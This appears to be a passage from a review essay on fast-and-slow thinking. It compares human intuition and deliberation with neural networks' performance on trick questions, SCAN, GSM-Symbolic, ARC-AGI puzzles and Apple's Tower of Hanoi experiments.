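In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticises the usual theory's assumption that only deliberation can produce the logical answer when a tempting answer conflicts with it. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity and thinks the evidence is against it. The assumption matters regardless of whether there are two kinds of thinking or one.

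Much of that evidence comes from two-response experiments. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven of these on the bat-and-ball problem. Participants first had to answer against a deadline while keeping something else in mind, which left them without the time and working memory that deliberation needs. They then saw the problem again and could think as long as they liked before giving a final answer. Each pair of answers fits one of four patterns.

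| First answer | Final answer | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Deliberation did not help |
| Wrong | Right | Deliberation corrected an intuition |
| Right | Right | The intuition was already correct |
| Right | Wrong | Deliberation did harm |

On the usual theory, nearly everyone who ends up with the right answer, 5 cents, should have started with 10. Bago and De Neys found that many of the people who solved the problem had already done so in the first, hurried round. If, to take invented numbers, 20 of every 30 people who solved it had the right answer from the start, deliberation would account for only a third of the successes. Their earlier paper, *Fast logic?*, reported the same pattern in four experiments with other reasoning problems. Across such studies, according to De Neys, most people who finish with the right answer began with it.

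A simpler method is to give some people less chance to think and compare their scores with everyone else's. In one of the largest studies of this kind, which De Neys cites, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) used a wide range of classic trick problems. Accuracy fell from 62 to 52 percent, so people with less chance to think still gave about five-sixths as many correct answers. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

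People who give the wrong intuitive answer also seem to notice that something is wrong. In one task, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays, one with 1 red marble out of 10 and the other with 9 out of 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10 percent against 9, but many people choose the large one because it holds more red marbles. If the large tray holds 11 red marbles instead, it has both more red marbles and the better odds. People who choose the large tray in both cases tend to be slower and less confident in the first, which suggests that they have registered the proportions without using them.

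These findings have limits. Most people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong in both rounds, so only a minority have correct intuitions about it. Meyer and Frederick remain unconvinced that most correct answers to it are intuitive. The theory doesn't say how many seconds of thought, or how much spare memory, count as deliberation, so a defender can always claim that participants deliberated a little in the first round. De Neys concedes that experiments can therefore never rule out exclusivity completely.

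A correct intuition may also be the product of earlier deliberation. In later two-response experiments by De Neys's group, most participants could solve new versions of the bat-and-ball problem in the first round after a short explanation, and the effect lasted at least two months. That fits Evans and Stanovich's view that a practised rule becomes intuitive. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned from its own slow search. Correct intuitions therefore do not refute the thin version of the theory, but they do mean that a logical answer, from a person or a machine, is poor evidence that any deliberation took place.

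### What makes people start deliberating

If intuition can't produce the logical answer, it is hard to explain how people know when to stop trusting it and deliberate. They can't rely on noticing a conflict between their intuition and the answer deliberation would give, because they don't know that answer until they have deliberated.

De Neys finds the same circularity in more elaborate proposals. In one, a less demanding form of deliberation checks every intuition. If this form can work out the logical answer, the more demanding form is unnecessary, and if it can't, it won't detect the conflict. In another, a third system compares the other two, but it can't do so until deliberation has finished. Sloman's theory, in which both systems always run side by side, avoids the circularity but wastes effort on easy questions. It also means that a quick intuition must either be held back until slow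 deliberation finishes or be used unchecked.

De Neys's own model drops exclusivity. Intuition can suggest several answers at once, each with its own strength. If one is much stronger, people go with it. If two are about equally strong, people feel uncertain, and once the uncertainty passes a threshold they deliberate until it falls again. Someone for whom "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2 would answer straight away, but with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 the same person would stop to think. A published commentary, *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, objects that even this framework constrains models of thinking unnecessarily, and questions whether it can be tested.

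The SOFAI system avoids the circle in much the same way, because it uses the fast solver's confidence and past record to decide whether to call the slow solver. The problem has mostly not arisen for language models, since a user or developer often sets how much they reason.

### Symbols in perception and automatic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought must have the structure of a language. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum revive the idea and apply it to processes that nobody would call deliberate. They look for representations with six properties:

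- They have separate parts.
- Their roles are independent of what fills them.
- They attribute properties to things, as a sentence does.
- They contain logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Many different inferences can use them.
- Their content is abstract and not tied to one sense, such as sight.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that these properties tend to occur together in vision, in infants, in other animals and in automatic social judgement.

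In vision, their main example is the "object file", a temporary record that the visual system keeps for each thing it is tracking. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992) briefly showed letters inside shapes, moved the shapes and then showed a letter inside one of them. People named the letter faster if it had appeared in that same shape before. The record links a letter to an object and keeps the link as the object moves, much as a variable holds a value. The benefit can carry over when a word replaces a picture of the same thing, so the record stores more than an image.

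Some logical inference also seems to be automatic. Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012), in *Deduction without awareness*, showed people an if-then statement about numbers and then flashed a second statement too briefly for them to notice. Participants only had to say whether a new number was odd or even, and they were faster when that number followed from the two statements. There was no such effect for inferences from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", so this automatic logic is narrow.

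If automatic likes and dislikes are mere associations, they should change slowly, through repetition. Mann and Ferguson (2015) told people about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses, and the participants formed a negative automatic reaction to him. They then learned that the houses had been on fire and that he was rescuing children. Their automatic reaction quickly became positive, as if it depended on the reason for his behaviour.

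This work is a bigger threat to the comparison between minds and machines than doubts about the number of systems. If intuition relies on symbols, a purely associative network lacks the basis for intuition as well as for deliberation, and adding a symbolic module for slow reasoning would not supply what intuition needs. The slogan that deep learning does System 1 but not System 2 would then be wrong about System 1. Networks that recognise faces and write fluent sentences would either have developed something like symbols or be doing these things differently from people.

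In a commentary published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the philosopher Ned Block replied that perception itself is picture-like and that the language-like records belong to perceptual working memory. That would restore part of the old pairing, because Evans and Stanovich define deliberation by its use of working memory. But it would not explain the unnoticed if-then inferences or the sudden change in attitude toward the burglar.

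David Chalmers, also a philosopher, separated two claims that are often made together: that the mind's representations have structure, and that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, as a classical program does. Chalmers accepts the first and rejects the second, and points out that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend only the first. Smolensky's grid for "Mary loves John" is an example of structured representation without rules applied to symbols.

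Chalmers's distinction seems right, and it makes the threat less serious. The experiments give good evidence that automatic processes bind values to roles and use abstract categories, but much less evidence that these processes run a classical program. A network could therefore have human-like intuition without any hand-written symbols if its training produced the right structure. Still, structured representation can't be unique to deliberation, which weakens any argument that engineers need symbols specifically for slow thinking.

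### Trick questions for language models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 problems modelled on Frederick's test and 50 questions with hidden false assumptions, and gave them to a series of OpenAI models. As the models grew, their mistakes at first became more human, because they understood the questions well enough to be misled. The ChatGPT models that followed mostly avoided these mistakes. They often wrote out their reasoning, but they stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented this. Their first guesses had improved, as people's do once they learn how the bat-and-ball problem works.

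That result no longer holds for leading models, which can now solve the puzzles. More recent work tests whether extra reasoning changes how models can be misled. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI agents shop in a simulated online grocery store. The agents ran on larger and smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either off or set high. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Some agents saw a neutral shop, some saw a product already selected, and some saw a cue about other people's choices.

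Both kinds of nudge worked. With reasoning set high, the agents became less likely to go along with the preselected product but more likely to follow other people. The first effect was concentrated in the larger models and the second in the smaller ones. Halimeh and colleagues see the human pattern here, in which deliberation weakens automatic influences, but they claim only a similarity of behaviour. But following the crowd is not obviously a mistake. A shopper who knows nothing about two brands of jam learns something from what others buy, and a model that reasons for longer may give such information more weight.

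Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, studied how knowledge is organised by building three word networks each for people and for two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, starting from about 12,000 words. One network represented intuition and linked words by free association, as "doctor" brings up "hospital". The other two represented deliberation and linked words through definitions and through categories. The three human networks were so different that merging any of them would have lost information, but this was not true of the models' networks. Gender stereotypes were also weaker in the human definitions and categories than in the human associations, while the models showed no consistent pattern.

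Abramski and colleagues conclude that language models lack some kinds of human conceptual knowledge, but their comparison is uneven. The human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that specialists compiled. The models had to produce all three when prompted. Ordinary people asked for definitions on the spot might also fall short of WordNet, and much larger models might come closer to it. Also, knowing that a neurologist is a kind of doctor doesn't count as deliberation on Evans and Stanovich's definition, since most people recall it without effort.

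### Same answers, different mechanisms

Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, warn against concluding that a model thinks as people do, even if it matches them on every one of these tests. They divide research on neural networks into a classical period, before about 2010, and a modern one. Classical researchers mostly used networks to find out what a theory implied. One of them, James McClelland, wrote in 2009 that a good fit to the data never shows that a model is the true explanation. Modern researchers, according to Guest and Martin, often treat accurate prediction as the goal, and some equate it with understanding.

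The mistake they warn against is called affirming the consequent. If a network works as the mind does, it should behave as people do, but behaving as people do doesn't prove that it works as the mind does, just as wet streets don't prove that it has rained. The algebra program and the two-weight network from the bat-and-ball example give the same price for every pair of numbers, but only the program uses an equation.

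The wrong answers raise the same problem. When GPT-3 answered "10 cents", it may have subtracted, as many people do, or it may have repeated an answer that often follows this puzzle in text. We can't tell which from the answer alone. Changing the numbers helps, because a memorised answer would still be "10 cents", and looking inside the network can help more.

Guest and Martin's argument applies equally to people who cite odd mistakes as proof that a model cannot reason. An error that a person wouldn't make shows that the model works differently from a person, but it may still be reasoning.

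## Whether networks can recombine what they have learned

We learn little from a network's right answer if the question, or a very similar one, was in its training data. Some researchers therefore test networks on new combinations of familiar parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected any network without symbolic structure to fail such tests.

### Jumping twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind. A network reads a command in simplified English and outputs the sequence of actions that carries it out. For "jump around right", the correct output is RTURN JUMP (turn right, then jump) repeated four times. Thirteen words and a small grammar generate 20,910 commands. Someone who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean should understand "jump twice" without being taught it.

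Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. They trained 180 versions, held back different commands for each test, and recorded the best version's accuracy.

| Commands held back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| Every command that combines "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
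| Every command that combines "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks were good at filling gaps in their training data. One got about 93 percent right after training on only 4 percent of the commands. But they could not apply "twice" to a verb that had appeared only by itself in training. "Turn left" was easier than "jump" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". The network's internal vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, where 1 means the same direction. The closest vector to "jump" scored 0.15, so what the network had learned from "run twice" did not carry over to "jump". Marcus's copying network failed on odd numbers for much the same reason.

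Even the successes were strange. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

It is debatable whether the "jump" test is fair. A learner who has only seen "jump" alone has no evidence that it behaves like "walk", and Lake and Baroni accept that this may be too little to go on. So they added some combined commands to the training. The best network reached 38.3 percent with 8 of them and 88.4 percent with 32. This improvement was gradual, whereas a learner with a rule would have improved suddenly. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that recurrent networks still did not learn the rules in a follow-up study that only rearranged familiar words, as in "jump around right". Convolutional networks, a design best known from image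 recognition, did better but made unsystematic errors.

SCAN is weak evidence about deliberation, because people can follow an instruction like "jump twice" without deliberating. If anything, the failures suggest that these networks lacked something human intuition has.

### A new language every time

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, again used a standard network design, this time a small transformer, but changed the training. In each training episode, the network received 14 examples from a tiny made-up language and had to work out the meaning of other phrases in it. The same words meant something else in the next episode, so memorising their meanings did not help. After 100,000 episodes, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a language it had never seen.

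The study also tested 25 people on the same language. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" tripled the word before it. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", you work out the part before "kiki" (green, red, green) and put blue in front of it. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time and the network 82.4 percent. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent.

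These scores are close partly by design. Lake and Baroni also wanted to model human mistakes, so they mixed typical ones into the training answers at about the rate people made them. It is more telling that the network from the best of ten training runs made no errors when it always gave its most probable answer.

The method also worked on the "jump" commands in SCAN. A transformer trained in the usual way got 99.27 percent of them wrong. When Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the words between episodes, so that the network had to look up "jump" in the examples it had just been given, it got only 0.22 percent wrong. But the network still got every answer wrong on commands that needed longer action sequences. It also failed completely on new sentence structures in COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when the new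 task resembles the training tasks, even if every phrase in it is new.

Critics think this concedes the main point. Tim Woydt, Kristian Kersting and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that the network succeeds only within a very narrow set-up, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge still stands. Lake and Baroni themselves say that children do not learn from thousands of artificial grammars, though they do get years of practice and schooling. The critics are right that the skill is narrow, but the experiment refutes the claim that a standard network cannot become systematic without built-in rules. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports the same effect with a different task, in which networks had to combine colours and animals in new ways.

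The network produced the coloured circles directly, without writing intermediate steps, using three layers to process the question and three to generate the answer. A network can therefore learn to quickly recombine familiar parts, and a system that can do this is not necessarily deliberating.

### Smaller kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) also tested this on language models, using school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled the blanks in 50 different ways to make 50 versions of the test, all requiring the same reasoning. The 25 models they tested wrote out their steps before answering.

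The models' scores varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but most of it could be luck. If a model had an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points. (The gap would be smaller if some questions were always easy and others always hard.)

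The averages are better evidence. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range of scores on their variants, often by more than one standard deviation. The originals may have leaked into the training data, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, or those 100 questions may be slightly easier than their variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, the average drop was negligible.

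Accuracy also fell as the problems got longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $6 + $25 = $31. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total down to $24. The longest version also takes 25 percent off bills over $10, which brings the total down to $18. Both people and models have more chances to slip on longer problems, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the models reasoned badly or made ordinary slips.

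The most famous result came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent, and even o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, became significantly less accurate. Most models did no better when shown eight worked variants of the same question without the irrelevant clause.

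Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi mistake does look like imitation, since numbers in school problems are nearly always there to be used. But people make much the same mistake in the bat-and-ball problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with a schoolchild who understands mathematics, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. The result does show that the models of 2024 could write a tidy chain of steps without checking whether each step made sense.

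Language models have changed a great deal since then. In July 2026 OpenAI mentioned in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem about networks of points and lines. Every step in that proof may resemble something in the training data, but the model would then have combined familiar steps in a way nobody had before, which is the ability in dispute. The proof doesn't show whether the model has the separate weakness of being distracted by irrelevant clauses.

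### Abstraction over values and over programs

Chollet separates two kinds of abstraction. Abstraction over values compares things by how close they are and blends the close ones into a typical case, which is how a network recognises a new photograph of a cat. Abstraction over programs compares procedures and looks for an exact structure they share.

In the price puzzles, a learner that abstracts over values has seen that a total of $1.10 and a difference of $1.00 give 5 cents. If the total is $1.12, it will guess something near 5 cents, which is close to the correct answer of 6. But it has seen nothing similar to the banana and bagel puzzle, where the total is $0.37 and the difference is $0.13. A learner that abstracts over programs recognizes that (1.10 − 1.00) / 2 and (0.37 − 0.13) / 2 are the same calculation with two numbers that vary, so it can solve any puzzle of this kind.

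Chollet links the two kinds to System 1 and System 2 and thinks that deep learning is good at the first but needs help with the second. Finding the right program is hard because there are so many candidates. A program of five steps, each chosen from 100 operations, has 100⁵, or ten billion, possible versions. Chollet wants a network to supply the intuition for this search. If it can narrow each step to the five most promising operations, only 5⁵ = 3,125 programs are left, and a computer can try them all. AlphaGo's network narrowed the choice of moves in the same way. In 2025 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to work on this.

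### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that were meant to reward abstraction over programs and make memorising useless. As Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, has to find the rule that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and then applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement, and same and different.

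In one puzzle from the original set, every "before" is a 3 × 3 grid with some squares coloured and the others black, and every "after" is a 9 × 9 grid. The large grid is made up of nine 3 × 3 blocks, one for each square of the small grid. If the square is coloured, its block is a copy of the whole small grid, and if the square is black, its block is entirely black. Most people see the rule within a minute or so, and a programmer can write it in a few lines of code.

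ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, drops puzzles that a computer could solve by trying everything, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 puzzles each. The public set is open to anyone. The semi-private set is hidden, but some outside companies may have seen it when their models were tested on it. The organisers have never shared the private set. At least two people solved each puzzle in these sets within two attempts, but that doesn't mean an average person would solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that online workers averaged 64 percent on the public test set of the original version.

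In early 2025, no system on the public leaderboards scored above 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to IntuitionLabs. By November 2026, the best models had reached 98.5 percent on the original puzzles and more than 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Results* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

The figures below come from different kinds of systems and different test sets, so a gap of a few points between two rows means little. The entry by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, won the 2026 contest, which requires systems to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another contest entry. *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (Symbolica, 2026) describes the company's way of running other companies' models. NVARC won the 2025 contest (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

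| System | What it is | Test set | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | General model | Semi-private | 95.8% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | General model | Semi-private | 94.2% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | General model | Semi-private | 93.8% |
| Fields Model | Built for the contest | Private | 91.25% |
| Frieder's agents | Open model that writes and tests programs, adapted to the contest | Contest leaderboard | 87.22% |
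| Symbolica's agents with Claude Opus 4.6 | General model that writes and runs code | Public | 85.28% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Symbolic program plus neural network | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% |
| NVARC | Neural network built for the contest | Private | 24.03% |
| AlexNot | Symbolic program only | Public | 13.33% |

Writing programs helps weaker models. Symbolica's method raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. In Frieder's system, several agents each write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples, and another agent inspects and corrects the results. This is close to what Chollet proposed, with a language model supplying the intuition. But the general models at the top of the table don't need a purpose-built program search around them, so either the search is unnecessary or the models now do it themselves as they reason.

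The "program" can also be written in English. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes first searching over Python programs and then replacing them with English instructions. The model Grok-4 wrote 30 sets of instructions for each puzzle. If none worked perfectly on the examples, it revised the best five, and if that failed too, it wrote five more after seeing those five together. The instructions are symbolic in that they consist of words, but only a neural network can carry them out.

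Of the tests in this area, ARC-AGI-2 comes closest to what Evans and Stanovich mean by deliberation. A solver usually has to suppose that some rule holds, work out what the "after" grid would look like, and drop the rule if the result doesn't match. A correct grid doesn't prove that this happened. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. A system like that may well be recognising rules quickly instead of testing them one at a time.

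### AlexNot

Case and Danger asked how far a system could get with no neural network. Their system, AlexNot, looks for the rule that best compresses the examples, meaning a short program that reproduces them with few errors. For the 3 × 3 puzzle, "copy the picture into every coloured square's block" is far shorter than a list of the colours of 81 squares for every example. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the better candidate programs and varies them. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the common ideas behind the puzzles, steer the search towards promising candidates.

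AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles, or 13.33 percent. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle, compared with about $0.20 for NVARC. They compare AlexNot's score with the top three in the 2025 contest, where third place scored 12.6 percent. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, because contestants were scored on hidden puzzles, while developers can study the public ones as they work.

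Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, which works in nearly the opposite way. According to NVIDIA, whose team built NVARC, large models wrote a big collection of artificial puzzles in advance. Smaller models trained on these and then adjusted their weights to each test puzzle's few examples. Together the two systems scored 31.53 percent. IntuitionLabs lists NVARC alone at 27.64 percent, without giving the test set. If that was the same leaderboard, adding AlexNot raised the score by about four points. The combined score is seven and a half points above NVARC's 24.03 percent on the private set, but that set has different puzzles.

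The four-point gain is useful because AlexNot costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't show that mixing neural and symbolic methods has a special benefit. Two systems that fail on different puzzles usually do better together, even if both are neural. AlexNot's own score is more informative because it shows that a program can find unfamiliar rules by explicit search, without learned intuition. The search stalls quickly, though, and AlexNot failed on 104 puzzles. Its intuition came from the people who wrote its pattern detectors. Case and Danger say they do not want AI to return to purely symbolic methods.

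### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that a player gets a grid of 64 × 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. The best general model scored 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent in July.

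Much of that weakness came from ARC Prize's standard test set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports results from both set-ups and lists the second as a "provider adapter".

| Model | Own notes only | With earlier reasoning kept |
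|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

In psychological terms, the adapter gives the model a better working memory, which deliberation needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". A game takes many moves, and the model sees the effect of each one before it chooses the next, so it can work things out over the course of the game even if it hardly thinks before each move. This fits the view that deliberation consists of repeated quick judgements.

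Zeng and colleagues also improved results by having models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games without this method and 95.35 percent with it. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they reran the model at a higher setting on any game where it scored below 80 and kept the better result. The weights were the same in both cases, so the network already had most of the ability it needed but lacked a good way to use it.

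GPT-6 Astra also invented a notation. Its notes include lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, changes to parts of a machine that the model identified by colour number. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. Marcus has a point, because the notes bind values to names, as *The Algebraic Mind* demanded. But the model came up with the notation while playing, without ARC Prize supplying it. This fits Browning and LeCun's view that a network can learn to use symbols better than it fits the claim that engineers have to build them in.

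Marcus also says that the key question is how robust the ability is. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence either, and points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. A player who guesses a rule can test it at once by making a move, but people who work on open-ended problems often wait much longer to find out whether they were right, and sometimes never do.

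## Whether networks can carry out long procedures

In the ARC-AGI games, the hard part is finding the rule. Once a symbolic program has a rule, it can apply that rule a million times without error, so a program that adds ten-digit numbers correctly will do the same for thousand-digit numbers. In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a public argument about whether neural networks can do anything similar.

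### Apple's four puzzles

Their best-known test was the Tower of Hanoi. Disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks need 7 moves, and each extra disk doubles the number and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They made each puzzle harder by adding pieces while keeping the rules the same. Each model attempted each size 25 times without tools, and a simulator checked every move. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made it a failure.

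| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one free space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
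| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one | Grows roughly in line with n | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but shorter ones near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

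Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models a solution procedure in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They expected this to help a lot, since following a procedure should be easier than discovering one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before.

This result is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure determined every move, than for Checker Jumping, where it was a general trial-and-error search that left the model to find the moves. To move eight disks, the Hanoi solver moves seven to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the seven on top of it. Each job of moving seven breaks down in the same way, so even this procedure is not a simple list of instructions, because the solver has to remember its place in up to eight nested jobs.

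The comparison between puzzles is harder to explain away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them.

### The replies

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses the reply as an error-ridden joke. It does contain errors, but one of its objections led Apple to change its paper.

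Lawsen's first objection, that long solutions exceed the models' output limits, is mostly wrong. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but the models failed at 8 or 9. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen therefore suggested that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models still failed in a repeat of the Hanoi test in which no output reached its limit.

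Lawsen was right that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat that holds three can't take more than five pairs across safely, but Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted the models as failing on puzzles with six or more. They removed those puzzles in a revised version of their paper. Their conclusion about River Crossing changed little, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

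Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. So the models knew the procedure, and having them write the program is the better way to get the puzzle solved. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps. Both sides are right, but about different abilities. A correct program shows that a model can state a general rule, but it is the computer running the program that carries out the steps reliably.

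### How small errors add up

A model that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail a long task most of the time. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves. If each move is right 99.9 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36 percent.

The same arithmetic explains much of the apparent collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2 percent of the time, which is what a model would score if it got 99.3 percent of its moves right. Adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success, so with nine disks it would succeed about 3 percent of the time. In 25 attempts, it could easily have no successes.

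The errors are probably not independent, though. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits real scores badly. They propose that attention is slightly off at every token, that these small errors tend to build up in the same direction, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the noise per token and q for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

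accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors, with both formulas set to match 18 percent at eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 66% | 96% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 56% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 5% |

The second formula gives near-perfect scores followed by a sudden drop, even though the model is the same at six disks and at eight. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks. It fitted most of them well and failed completely on one. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

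One of Apple's findings doesn't fit either formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks. A steady error rate can't explain the earlier mistakes on the longer puzzle, so the model may have applied the procedure differently at different sizes.

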